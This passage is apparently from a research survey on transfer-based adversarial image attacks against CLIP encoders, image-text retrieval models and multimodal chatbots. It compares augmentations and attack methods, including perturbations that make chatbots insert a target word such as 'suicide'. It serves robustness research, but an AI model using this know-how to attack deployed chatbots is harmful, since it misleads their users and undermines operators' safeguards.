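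Most of the CLIP encoders in this literature are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into a fixed grid of square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and adds a position embedding that marks the patch's place in the grid. With 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image becomes a grid of 16 by 16 tokens. If the image moves seven pixels to the right, half of each patch's content now comes from the neighbouring patch. If it moves 14 pixels, the same patches appear one column to the right, except at the edge, and get different position embeddings.

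In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the gradient. They studied M-Attack, a targeted attack on chatbots. At each step, M-Attack takes a random crop of the attacked image and moves the crop's embedding toward that of a random crop of the target image. They kept the target crop fixed, drew two crops of the attacked image, and compared the gradients where the two crops overlapped.

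The cosine similarity fell below 0.1 when the crops' overlap (their shared area divided by the total area they cover) was under 0.8. For two 200-pixel square crops, that is a sideways shift of about 22 pixels. Gradient maps from a ResNet-50, by comparison, stay much the same when crops overlap heavily. The proposed explanation for the difference is that a small shift relative to the patch grid changes every token, and attention then spreads each change to the other tokens.

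This doesn't contradict CLIP's consistency of 0.72, which was measured under tiny changes to pixel values with the image in place. A transformer's gradient can be fairly stable under such noise and still change almost completely when the image moves.

When both crops vary, as they do in M-Attack, gradients from successive steps have a similarity near zero. Zhao and colleagues' improved attack, M-Attack-V2, raises it to about 0.2, partly by averaging the gradients of several crops at each step. They bound the variance of an average over K crops by

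$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Here σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts of the gradients. If the attacker draws the crops independently, ρ̄ is zero and ten crops reduce the variance to a tenth.

A similarity of 0.2 is about what averaging over ten crops should give when single gradients barely agree. Suppose a single gradient has a squared length of 100, of which the part common to all crops supplies 2.4. Two such gradients then have a similarity of about 0.024. Averaging ten keeps the common part at 2.4 and shrinks the rest from 97.6 to about 9.8, so the common part's share rises to 2.4/12.2, or roughly 0.2. The cosine between the attack direction and the common part is the square root of that share, so it rises from about 0.15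 to 0.44. The calculation is rough because M-Attack-V2 also changes how it treats the target image.

These results suggest that transformer encoders benefit especially from methods that average many views at each step. DI, which uses a single view, can still help on transformers. In Jiang and Chen's test on new ImageNet surrogates, it added 13.2 points for ViT-B/16 and 23.3 for Swin-B, both ordinary classifiers. The patch grid therefore doesn't prevent DI from helping, so something else must make CLIP different from these classifiers.

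TI's blur has no justification if the gradient simply moves with the image. Zhao and colleagues' crop measurements rule out that case, but they don't show that blurring one gradient gives the same result as running the encoder on shifted images.

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023) raises a further problem for the smoothing explanation. It finds that methods that reduce the gradient's variance at the input still leave high variance in the transformer's internal blocks, and it proposes reducing the variance in each block instead. Averaging over views also smooths the gradient only at the input, so it may leave some of the variance inside the blocks.

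### What changes when the loss is a distance between embeddings?

A classifier's label gives a simple test of whether a view is still useful: the surrogate should still recognise the object. An embedding has no such threshold. Even a mild resize moves it somewhat, so an attack that compares a transformed view with the untransformed clean image measures two effects together:

$$f(T(x+\delta)) - f(x) = \big[f(T(x+\delta)) - f(T(x))\big] + \big[f(T(x)) - f(x)\big]$$

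The first bracket is the effect of the perturbation, and the second is the effect of the transformation. If the second is large, the loss can be high before the attack has changed the image. The attacker can remove the transformation's effect by comparing each view with the same view of the clean image. But the transformation also gives the attack a nonzero gradient at the start, where the gradient of the plain embedding loss is zero. An attack without augmentation has to start from random noise or use a different loss.

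M-Attack has a related problem because it crops the target image as well as the attacked image, so the goal changes along with the view that the attacker optimises. Zhao and colleagues argue that large random crops of the target can remove the object the attacker wants the chatbot to describe, which makes the goal unstable. Their attack applies only mild transformations to the target and adds a few related images as extra goals.

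The smoothing theorem extends more easily to vision-language encoders. It requires a bound on the gradient's length but does not use labels, so it applies to any embedding loss whose gradient is bounded in this way.

### How do chatbots prepare the image?

The victim's preprocessing can change the patch grid even when its encoder is closely related to the surrogate. The LLaVA model that Malik and colleagues use has a CLIP encoder that takes 336-pixel images, whereas many CLIP encoders take 224-pixel ones. Preprocessing therefore enlarges a perturbation computed at 224 pixels by half in each dimension. With 14-pixel patches, the grid also changes from 16 by 16 to 24 by 24, and each patch covers a square about nine pixels wide in the original image. Some chatbots also cut large images into tiles and encode each tile separately, so the encoder may receive an enlarged part of an object.

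Perturbations trained on resized and shifted views would plausibly survive these steps better, but the classifier results offer little support for an extra gain. Inception-v3 takes 299-pixel images and the other three victims in Jiang and Chen's main experiment take 224-pixel ones, yet DI helped about as much on Inception-v3 as on the others. Tiling is a much larger change than this difference in input size, so the comparison provides little evidence about chatbots that use tiling.

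### Do different encoders rely on the same parts of an image?

The views of an image work as an ensemble only to the extent that the victim responds to the same differences between them as the surrogate does. Liu and colleagues identify two kinds of difference that should affect both convolutional networks and transformers: local content (which pixels fall within each patch or small neighbourhood) and spatial organisation (how the parts of the object fit together). In their example images, the early layers of both kinds of network respond to partly overlapping areas, such as object boundaries and strong textures. They didn't test CLIP, but its patches and position embeddings make it sensitive to the same two factors.

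*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang et al.) reports much less agreement between vision-language encoders. It maps how important each patch is to each model, then compares the top 20% of patches in pairs of maps. Overlap is the number of patches in both top groups divided by the number in either. CLIP-L and CLIP-B are larger and smaller versions of CLIP. The text-guided map uses a caption to find the patches that contribute most to CLIP's match between image and text.

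| Maps compared | Overlap of top 20% | Rank correlation over all patches |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP-L | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP-B | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-L | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-B | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| SigLIP and text-guided map | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| LLaVA and text-guided map | 0.223 | 0.325 |

If the top patches in two maps were random, the maps would have an overlap of about 0.11, because they would share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%. The overlap between most models is therefore close to chance, and only SigLIP and CLIP-L overlap somewhat more.

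Zhang and colleagues conclude that a perturbation aimed at one encoder's important regions will often miss the victim's. The LLaVA rows make this less certain. LLaVA uses CLIP-L as its encoder, yet its map agrees with CLIP-L's no better than chance, and no better than it agrees with CLIP-B's. But attacks computed on CLIP-L spoiled far more of LLaVA's captions than attacks computed on CLIP-B. Overlap between these maps is evidently a poor guide to transfer, perhaps because the regions that receive the most attention are not the ones where changes affect the output most.

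The evidence for the text-guided regions is better. Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the patches in these regions removed more keywords from the captions than hiding the same number of random patches. VT-Attack, an earlier attack on encoders, affected only 41% of the most relevant fifth of these patches.

Augmentation might spread the perturbation over more of the image, as BSR was designed to do by shuffling blocks to vary the surrogate's heatmap. The *Grounding-Driven Attack* comparison doesn't show whether augmentation also brings the perturbation closer to the regions that affect the victim's output. If the victim's output depends on features that don't affect the surrogate's output in any view, more views of the same kind are unlikely to help.

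### Does transfer follow the encoder or the language model?

Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders and the same 7-billion-parameter language model, Vicuna. Attacks transferred well between versions whose encoders belonged to the CLIP family, but much less well across encoder families. Sharing a language model was therefore not enough for an attack to transfer well.

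This fits the results of attacks on LLaVA from different surrogates, where CLIP-L/14 did best and DINOv2 did worst. It also suggests that augmentations such as resizing, shifting or recolouring an image can't give the surrogate the features that another encoder learned from other data. Using several encoders can supply at least some of those features. Zhao and colleagues chose surrogates with different patch sizes for M-Attack-V2 because perturbations transfer poorly between patch sizes. It is still unclear how much augmentation narrows the gap between families, because comparing encoders doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

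The argument from encoder families also applies only to chatbots with a separate vision encoder. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) calls these adapter-style models and notes that most of the largest models instead process images and text together from an early stage. An attacker targeting such a model may have no matching public encoder to look for, and results from LLaVA may generalize poorly to it.

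### What about adversarially trained CLIP encoders?

The Scissors Effect raises a practical question for vision-language encoders because adversarially trained versions of CLIP are publicly available. FARE and Sim-CLIP fine-tune ordinary CLIP on perturbed images while keeping its embeddings close to the originals. AdvXLCLIP is trained adversarially from the start on a very large collection of images and captions.

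Vision-language encoders differ greatly in robustness. Malik and colleagues put several encoders into LLaVA and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. Under their strongest attack, which had full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the average score fell from 100.3 to 1.1 with ordinary CLIP, from 87.6 to 13.0 with FARE, and from 96.1 to 41.6 with the large version of AdvXLCLIP.

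If these encoders behave like adversarially trained classifiers, DI should reduce transfer from them. Jiang and Chen didn't test any, so the closest evidence comes from adversarially trained transformers that classify images. The table shows how much DI changes the success rate of untargeted attacks against two ordinary classifiers, in percentage points.

| Surrogate | Swin | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
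| ResNet-50, ordinary | +13.0 | +15.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained at 4/255 | −12.3 | −18.7 |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| ViT-B with convolutional first layers, adversarially trained | −4.5 | −5.3 |

DI hurts the transformers too, but less than half as much as it hurts the ResNet. Malik and colleagues' noise experiment also suggests that an adversarially trained CLIP encoder has little instability for averaging to remove. They tested a LLaVA that combined AdvXLCLIP with further adversarial training of the rest of the model. The features of attacked images had a similarity of about 0.95 to those of clean images, and adding noise hardly changed that similarity. But stable features don't guarantee a stable gradient, and neither result shows how the gradient responds when the image shifts.

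FARE may be the most promising surrogate of the three for attacking ordinary CLIP-based chatbots. Slight adversarial training greatly improved transfer among classifiers, and FARE is somewhat robust while its embeddings remain close to those of the victim's encoder. AdvXLCLIP is more robust, but its separate pretraining may make it less similar to CLIP. Both points are inferences from other models. A direct test would attack an ordinary LLaVA using CLIP, FARE and AdvXLCLIP each as the surrogate, with and without DI, and repeat the comparison on a chatbot with an unrelated encoder. Until someone runs this test, evaluators who use one of these encoders as a surrogate have no good reason to leave DI on by default.

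## What does augmentation add between image-text retrieval models?

Attacks on image-text retrieval models usually change the caption as well as the image, and new attacks often introduce a new loss and a new augmentation together, so it is hard to tell how much of their reported gains comes from augmentation. In experiments that change only the augmentation, the effect on individual pairs of models ranges from almost nothing to a gain of nearly 40 percentage points. The gain depends mostly on the surrogate model and on how often the altered caption already succeeds without augmentation.

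### The standard test

Most papers use the same four models. ALBEF and TCL are fused models with the same architecture, including a ViT-B/16 transformer as the image encoder, but different training objectives. CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN are aligned models. CLIP-ViT also uses a ViT-B/16, and CLIP-CNN uses a ResNet-101. The attacker uses one model to alter an image and its caption, then tests the altered pair on the other three.

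The photographs come from Flickr30K (1,000 test images) or MSCOCO (5,000), with about five captions each. Text retrieval means finding the right caption for an image, and image retrieval is the reverse. The attacker may usually replace one word of the caption and change the image by 2/255 or 8/255 over ten steps. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below are success rates in percent for text retrieval at rank 1 on Flickr30K.

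The set-level guidance attack (SGA; Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-scale copies to this setting by averaging the gradient over the image at several sizes. In *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024) ran SGA with and without these copies, using ALBEF as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255. The first column comes from an attack that replaces one word and leaves the image unchanged.

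| Victim | Caption only | SGA without resized copies | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | 12.6 | 70.1 | 87.9 |
| CLIP-ViT | 29.3 | 30.6 | 36.7 |
| CLIP-CNN | 32.7 | 32.3 | 39.6 |

Without resized copies of the image, SGA does no better against the two CLIP models than an attack that only changes a word in the text. The image perturbation's effect on these models therefore seems to depend almost entirely on augmentation, although the comparison is rough because SGA chooses its replacement word differently. Against TCL, the image perturbation transfers well even without resizing, and resizing adds another 18 points.

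### Sampling along the attack's path

Gao and colleagues argued that SGA still overfits because all its copies are versions of the current adversarial image, which the surrogate has shaped. The clean image owes nothing to the surrogate. Their attack, DRA, therefore takes gradients at points inside a triangle whose corners are the clean image $x$, the previous adversarial image $x_{t-1}$ and the current one $x_t$:

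$$s = a\,x + b\,x_{t-1} + c\,x_t, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

Because the weights add up to one, the same point can be written as

$$s = x + b\,(x_{t-1} - x) + c\,(x_t - x)$$

A weighted average of the clean image and the previous and current adversarial images equals the clean image plus a weakened blend of the last two perturbations. For example, if a pixel has the value 100 in the clean image, 104 in the previous adversarial image and 106 in the current one, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 105, so the perturbation at that pixel shrinks from six levels to five.

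Each step of the attack then runs as follows:

1. Draw five points from the triangle.
2. Compute the surrogate's gradient at each point and turn it into a signed step.
3. Add each step to the current image on trial, and keep the point whose step moves the image's embedding furthest from the caption's.
4. Resize that point to several scales, add slight noise, and sum the gradients of these copies.
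5. Apply the resulting step to the current image $x_t$, not to the sampled point.

In their supplement, Gao and colleagues report that the chosen points were typically 60% to 85% current image, 5% to 25% previous image and 5% to 15% clean image. With steps of two levels and a budget of eight, a point in those ranges differs from the current image by less than two levels at any pixel. This is a much smaller change than resizing makes and resembles the neighbourhood sampling in Wang and He's variance tuning.

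DRA also changes the caption attack. SGA picks the replacement word that moves the caption furthest from the final adversarial image, while DRA scores each word against all three corners of the triangle and gives the clean image a weight of 0.6.

At 8/255 with ALBEF as the surrogate, DRA raised SGA's success from 36.7% to 46.3% on CLIP-ViT, from 39.6% to 49.6% on CLIP-CNN and from 87.9% to 91.6% on TCL. In the ablation, removing the triangle sampling lowered success the most on TCL, while removing the caption change lowered it the most on the CLIP models. In the tuning experiments, reducing the clean image's weight from 0.6 to 0.2 in the caption step alone lowered success on CLIP-ViT to about 42%, losing over four of the ten percentage points DRA had gained. Varying the number of points sampled from the triangle between three and seven made no consistent difference.

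Ren and colleagues reran SGA and DRA at 2/255, again with ALBEF as the surrogate, and the results raise more doubt about the sampling. Both methods attack the caption, then the image, then the caption again, but the rerun omitted the second caption attack.

| Victim | SGA | DRA | SGA, one caption attack | DRA, one caption attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | 45.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| CLIP-ViT | 32.4 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 36.6 |
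| CLIP-CNN | 35.1 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 42.7 |

DRA's lead of 2 to 4.5 points shrinks to less than 1 point, and on CLIP-CNN it disappears. Most of DRA's advantage at this budget apparently came from a less harmful second caption attack. The triangle is very small at 2/255, so sampling from it may matter more at 8/255.

### The "adversarial evolution triangle"

*Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, divides the triangle into six regions by the order of the three weights and compares them to find the best one. Transfer was highest when the clean image had the largest weight and the current image the smallest. It was lowest when the previous image had the largest weight and the clean image the smallest.

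In the best region, the clean image has a weight of at least a third, so the sampled perturbation has at most about two thirds of its full strength. The points DRA chose were much nearer the current image. DRA selects points by their effect on the surrogate, and that effect may predict transfer poorly.

The new attack, SA-AET, also changes the loss. Jia and colleagues compute the embeddings of a set of captions, find the directions they span, and project both image and text embeddings onto those directions before measuring similarity. The projection is meant to discard image features that have no counterpart in any caption.

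Adding only the projection to DRA raised the success rate from 46.3% to 49.1% on CLIP-ViT and from 49.6% to 53.5% on CLIP-CNN. The complete attack reached 55.6% and 57.2%. The remaining gains of 6.5 points on CLIP-ViT and 3.7 on CLIP-CNN presumably come from sampling in the better region.

Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical argument based on interaction, which is how much the joint effect of changing two pixels differs from the sum of their separate effects. Earlier research had found that perturbations with less interaction tend to transfer better. The formula printed for the new attack should reduce to SGA's when $a = b = 0$, but it doesn't. Repeating the expansion gives a difference after $t$ steps of

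$$I_{\mathrm{SGA}} - I_{\mathrm{triangle}} = B\,t(t-1)(a\,t + 2b)$$

The argument requires the curvature term $B$ to be positive. If it is, triangle sampling lowers interaction, as Jia and colleagues conclude. But with more than two steps, the difference is largest at $a = 1$, where every step uses the clean image's gradient. This amounts to the single-step attack, which transferred worse than MI between classifiers. The argument therefore supports moving toward the clean image but doesn't show how far to move.

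DRA and SA-AET did not improve on SGA against adversarially trained CLIP models. When Ren and colleagues attacked one such model, FARE, with examples made on ALBEF at a perturbation budget of 2/255, SGA succeeded 41.6% of the time, DRA 38.2% and SA-AET 38.6%. The order was similar against TeCoA, another adversarially trained CLIP.

### Augmenting captions and mixing images

*SA-Attack* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2023) augments both modalities, using augmented text to attack the image and augmented images to attack the text. The attacker first produces an altered caption, then creates variants of the clean and altered captions by replacing words with synonyms and by randomly inserting, swapping and deleting words. The attacker then pushes the image away from all of these captions. Finally, the attacker uses SIA to create block-transformed copies of the clean and adversarial images, which guide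 the choice of the final caption.

He and colleagues use SGA's resized copies, not SIA's transformations, to compute the gradient that perturbs the image. This may be why SA-Attack's gains over SGA are small. The largest was from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, where the success rate rose from 39.6% to 45.7%. For the other pairs of models, SA-Attack beat SGA by 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points on Flickr30K. Increasing the number of SIA copies from four to twelve had no consistent effect.

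Mixing in this field began with universal perturbations, where the attacker computes one fixed pattern and adds it to every image. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (2024) introduced an attack called ETU and a mixing method for it, ScMix. ScMix combines views of the same image (self-mix) and, much as Admix does, blends in a different image (cross-mix). The aim is to make the data more varied while keeping its meaning, so that the original captions still fit.

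Transfer to another model is harder for a pattern than for a perturbation made for one image, because the pattern also has to work on images the attacker never used. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) found that, on MSCOCO at rank 10, ETU patterns from CLIP-ViT succeeded about 70% of the time on CLIP-CNN but only 12% to 14% on TCL. A newer attack reached 17% to 26% on TCL. These results compare whole attacks, so they are weak evidence about the effect of mixing itself.

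### Shuffling one corner of the image

LSSA, the attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models via Local Shuffle* (Liu, Zhou and He, 2025), changes the image gradient directly. It picks one quarter of the image at random, cuts that quarter into four blocks and shuffles them, leaving the rest of the image intact. At each step, it averages the gradients of 20 copies shuffled this way.

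Local shuffling was chosen because retrieval depends on where things are in a picture. With ALBEF as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 2/255, shuffling blocks across the whole image lowered the attack success rate on ALBEF from 97.2% to 92.0%, while local shuffling kept it at 96.5%. Local shuffling also transferred better to TCL, with 56.2% against 48.3%, but the difference on the CLIP models was under two percentage points.

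LSSA's caption step gives half the weight to the clean image and half to 20 random points near the adversarial image. The attack also adds momentum. From CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, the full attack beat SGA by 7.67 points in text retrieval and 7.89 in image retrieval. From ALBEF to TCL, it led by 14.75 points in text retrieval, and the ablation shows the source of that lead.

| Attack, ALBEF to TCL | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
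|---|---|---|
| SGA | 44.7 | 55.6 |
| SGA with two of its three stages | 45.4 | 56.9 |
| The same, with local shuffling | 52.8 | 61.1 |
| The same, with sampled images in the caption step | 56.2 | 64.5 |
| The same, with momentum (full LSSA) | 59.4 | 65.6 |

Shuffling accounts for about half of the gain in text retrieval, and the caption step and momentum account for most of the rest. Shuffling contributes less on the CLIP models. Removing it from the full attack lowered results by 1.3 points on CLIP-ViT and 0.7 on CLIP-CNN, while LSSA led SGA by 3.1 and 5.5 points on those models. This breakdown uses ALBEF as the surrogate, so it can't be applied directly to the 7.67 points for transfer from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN.

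### One attack with four augmentations

The most informative ablation comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*. Their attack, SADCA, alternates between caption and image for five rounds, with ten image steps in each. Besides pushing the image away from its own captions $t_m$, it pulls the image toward 20 randomly chosen captions $n_k$ that belong to other images:

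$$\min_{x'} \; \sum_{m} \cos(x', t_m) - 0.2 \sum_{k=1}^{20} \cos(x', n_k)$$

Here cos stands for the similarity between embeddings. A second term of the same form uses the altered captions.

To augment the input, the attacker makes ten copies of the image at every step. The attacker crops each copy to between 40% and 80% of its area, enlarges it to full size, and applies a random change such as a rotation, flip or brightness adjustment. The attacker also joins pairs of altered captions into longer ones.

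The supplement to the SADCA paper replaces this augmentation with DI, SIA or BSR while keeping the loss and the alternation fixed. The perturbation budget is 8/255. Each number below is the average attack success over the three victim models for the surrogate named at the top.

| Augmentation | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 80.9 | 84.5 | 59.6 | 36.7 | 65.4 |
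| SIA | 81.1 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 55.6 | 76.3 |
| BSR | 84.9 | 88.8 | 85.5 | 50.2 | 77.4 |
| SADCA's own | 88.4 | 88.1 | 90.7 | 60.7 | 82.0 |

The choice of augmentation changes the average by almost 17 points. DI probably scores lower partly because it uses a single view. SADCA's own augmentation leads BSR by less than five points, and some of that lead may come from the joined captions. With TCL as the surrogate, BSR does slightly better than SADCA's augmentation. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks across the whole image, so its good results suggest that retrieval attacks don't need to leave most of the picture in place.

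DI does about as well as SIA with ALBEF or TCL as the surrogate, but 25 points worse with CLIP-ViT. Transformers' sensitivity to shifts alone can't explain this difference, because all three surrogates use a ViT-B/16. The surrogates were trained differently, and the victim models also differ between columns.

### What SIA adds to older attacks

The ablation above has no row without augmentation, but in other experiments in the supplement, Li and colleagues ran SGA and SA-AET with and without SIA, for 10 or 50 steps. The figures are again averages over three victims. Results with ALBEF as the surrogate were similar to those with TCL.

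| Attack | Steps | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 10 | 57.0 | 33.6 | 24.5 |
| SGA | 50 | 50.8 | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| SGA with SIA | 10 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 29.5 |
| SGA with SIA | 50 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 30.3 |
| SA-AET | 10 | 71.6 | 48.9 | 35.1 |
| SA-AET | 50 | 72.6 | 57.0 | 42.0 |
| SA-AET with SIA | 10 | 78.2 | 65.7 | 38.5 |
| SA-AET with SIA | 50 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 51.1 |

At ten steps, SIA adds 24 points to SGA with CLIP-ViT as the surrogate, 13 with TCL and only 5 with CLIP-CNN. SA-AET gains less, perhaps because its triangle sampling already reduces some of the same overfitting.

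SIA helped SGA most when attacks were transferred from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, raising success from 53.3% to 81.5% with ten steps and from 49.4% to 89.0% with 50 steps. At rank 10, success with ten steps rose from 25.3% to 55.1%. Changing one word of the caption succeeds only about 6% of the time by that measure, so the improvement must come mainly from the image.

Running SGA for more steps lowers its transfer, but raises it when SIA is added. The drop matches how plain iterative attacks behaved on classifiers. SIA apparently lets the attacker use extra steps without overfitting as much. In SA-AET, the two changes reinforce each other. With CLIP-ViT as the surrogate, 40 more steps alone add 8 points and SIA alone adds 17, but together they add 35.

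On MSCOCO, the gain depends on the surrogate in the same way. SIA and 50 steps together raised SGA's average from 52.8% to 73.2% with CLIP-ViT as the surrogate, but only from 46.0% to 47.4% with CLIP-CNN.

SADCA leads the published version of SA-AET by 17 to 42 points, depending on the surrogate. When SA-AET uses SIA and the same 50 steps, the lead falls to between 2 and 10 points.

When all the attacks use SIA and the same number of steps, SGA succeeds 59.2% of the time averaged over the four surrogates, SA-AET 76.3%, and SADCA's loss and alternation also 76.3%. If the runs used the same number of SIA copies, SADCA's loss adds nothing on average over SA-AET's. It helps by 4.5 points with CLIP-CNN as the surrogate and hurts by two to three with ALBEF and TCL. SADCA's average lead over the strengthened SA-AET comes from replacing SIA with its own augmentation. The 17-point gap between SGA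 and SA-AET comes from the projected loss, the triangle sampling and the caption step, not from augmentation.

### How much does the caption contribute?

Ren and colleagues took the opposite approach and improved mainly the caption attack. Their method, SimVLA, makes three changes to the usual procedure:

- It uses the image's embedding to decide which word of the caption to replace, whereas earlier attacks looked only at the text.
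- It deletes the word least relevant to the picture before attacking the image.
- It skips the second caption attack.

The image attack combines momentum with an existing optimiser that searches for flat regions of the loss. SimVLA succeeded 52.5% of the time when transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at 2/255, compared with 37.8% for SA-AET. The next table shows the results when Ren and colleagues undid one change at a time, always using ALBEF as the surrogate.

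| Change undone | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 56.7 | 63.7 |
| Choosing the word with the image | 41.6 | 50.2 | 60.9 |
| Deleting the least relevant word | 51.5 | 57.2 | 63.5 |
| Skipping the second caption attack | 45.8 | 51.8 | 62.7 |
| Flat-region optimiser | 50.7 | 55.1 | 59.4 |

The two changes to the caption attack matter most against the CLIP models, while the image optimiser matters most against TCL. The same division appeared in DRA's ablation.

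SimVLA uses transformed images for a different purpose, which is to choose the word. It does this by averaging the embeddings of four noisy copies of the image. Ren and colleagues also tried scaling, rotation and cropping instead of noise. Switching from scaling to rotation raised attack success by 2.0 points on CLIP-ViT and 0.3 on TCL but lowered it by 0.6 on CLIP-CNN, and no transformation was best on all three models.

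The choice of transformation can matter in these attacks. In SADCA's ablation, where the transformed copies enter the image gradient, replacing one augmentation with another changed the average by up to 17 points. The choice may matter less where the copies help to select words, since a rough estimate of what the picture shows is probably enough for that.

The perturbation budget also affects which part of an attack appears to matter. On transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, SimVLA's lead over SA-AET fell from 14.7 points at 2/255 to 8.1 at 8/255 and 0.9 at 16/255, so better word choice helps less as the image perturbation grows stronger. LSSA largely changes the image attack, and its lead over SGA on transfer from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN grew from 7.7 points at 2/255 to 22.4 at 8/255.

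Letting SimVLA replace two words in a caption instead of one raised its success on CLIP-ViT from 52.5% to 69.3%, nearly as much as multiplying the image budget by eight. A retrieval test meant to measure augmentation should therefore leave the captions unchanged, or at least report the image attack separately.

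## How much does each augmentation add against open multimodal chatbots?

DI, TI, SIA and Admix each roughly double the rate at which an attack makes the BLIP-2 family of chatbots write one chosen word, while SI lowers it. With another target word and another measure, DI and TI appear to weaken the attack. Both results come from *Transfer Attack for Bad and Good* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024; first circulated as *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*), which has the broadest side-by-side comparison of augmentations on open chatbots.

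### Eight augmentations, thirteen chatbots

Cheng and colleagues run the whole surrogate chatbot, including its language model, instead of only its vision encoder. Given the prompt $p$, "describe the image", and a target word $w$, the attacker lowers

$$J(\delta) = -\log P(w \mid x+\delta,\, p)$$

so the surrogate becomes more likely to write $w$. The attack takes 1,000 plain sign steps of 1/255 each, without momentum, within a budget of 16/255. Making adversarial versions of the 300 MSCOCO photographs takes about 24 hours on one graphics card.

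The experiment tests perturbations made on InstructBLIP against eight victims: four versions of BLIP-2, two other versions of InstructBLIP and two of MiniGPT-4. It tests perturbations made on LLaVA-1.5 against five other versions of LLaVA. Every victim has the same type of vision encoder as its surrogate, which is EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 for the first eight victims and CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels for the LLaVA models. The experiment therefore measures transfer between language models and between the connectors that pass image information to them. In the conference version, published a year later, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) likewise limit their conclusion to transfer across language models when the encoder stays the same.

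The two groups also use different image sizes. *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (Gu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that perturbations made for 224-pixel models transfer poorly to LLaVA's 336-pixel input. It too attacks LLaVA only with perturbations made on LLaVA.

### Making the victim write a chosen word

The target word in the first task is "suicide", which stands for harmful content inserted into an answer. An attack succeeds if the word appears anywhere in the victim's reply. No clean image produced the word. The table gives success rates in percent. The first column shows results for one of the four BLIP-2 models, and each of the others shows an average over all victims in a model family.

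| Augmentation | BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B | BLIP-2 (4) | InstructBLIP (2) | MiniGPT-4 (2) | LLaVA (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 16.5 | 24.8 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| SI | 15.6 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Brightness change | 34.6 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Pasted patch | 32.9 | 29.9 | 24.8 | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| SIA | 40.5 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| TI | 41.2 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 10.3 | 13.5 |
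| Admix | 41.5 | 33.5 | 36.4 | 10.3 | 21.4 |
| DI | 49.2 | 36.1 | 37.1 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Printed words | 53.5 | 53.8 | 62.0 | 26.3 | 18.0 |

DI's best result is a gain of almost 28 points on BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B. It adds about 20 points on average across the BLIP-2 models, 12 on InstructBLIP and only 4 on MiniGPT-4.

The encoder can't explain MiniGPT-4's resistance, because the surrogate uses the same one. Like BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 passes the encoder's output through a Q-Former, a small network that uses a set of learned queries to pick out visual information. The perturbation presumably loses its effect after that, in MiniGPT-4's added linear layer and different language model. The scoring rule doesn't explain the resistance either, because MiniGPT-4's long replies give the target word more chances to appear.

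On LLaVA, the attack almost never works without augmentation. DI raises its success from 2.0% to 5.2% on the two LLaVA-1.5 victims and from 1.7% to 22.5% on the three LLaVA-1.6 victims, even though the surrogate is a LLaVA-1.5. A perturbation that survives resizing and shifting should transfer better to LLaVA-1.6, which encodes enlarged tiles of an image as well as the whole. Admix and printed words also do much better on LLaVA-1.6 without resizing anything, so the newer models may simply be easier to push toward this word once a perturbation transfers.

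### Why does SI fail when changing the brightness works?

SI lowers success on all three families that use EVA-CLIP and makes no difference on LLaVA. Cheng and colleagues also tested a simple brightness change, which raised the BLIP-2 average from 16.5% to 26.4%, so darkening alone does not explain SI's lower success. SI's darkest copies may be too dark for the surrogate to describe.

The update rule could make this worse. The darkened copies normally contribute little to SI's averaged gradient. But Cheng and colleagues' algorithm for printed words processes one altered copy per step and keeps only the sign of the gradient. If they ran SI this way, with one brightness level per step, four steps in five would follow a darkened copy at full strength. This is a guess about the implementation, but it would explain why SI hurts here after helping against ordinary classifiers.

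### TI and shifted perturbations

TI comes close to DI on every family. This is unexpected because TI added almost nothing to MI in the 2026 classifier benchmark. One difference is that the chatbot attack doesn't use momentum. TI may provide some of the smoothing over steps that momentum provides in MI, though no experiment here tests that.

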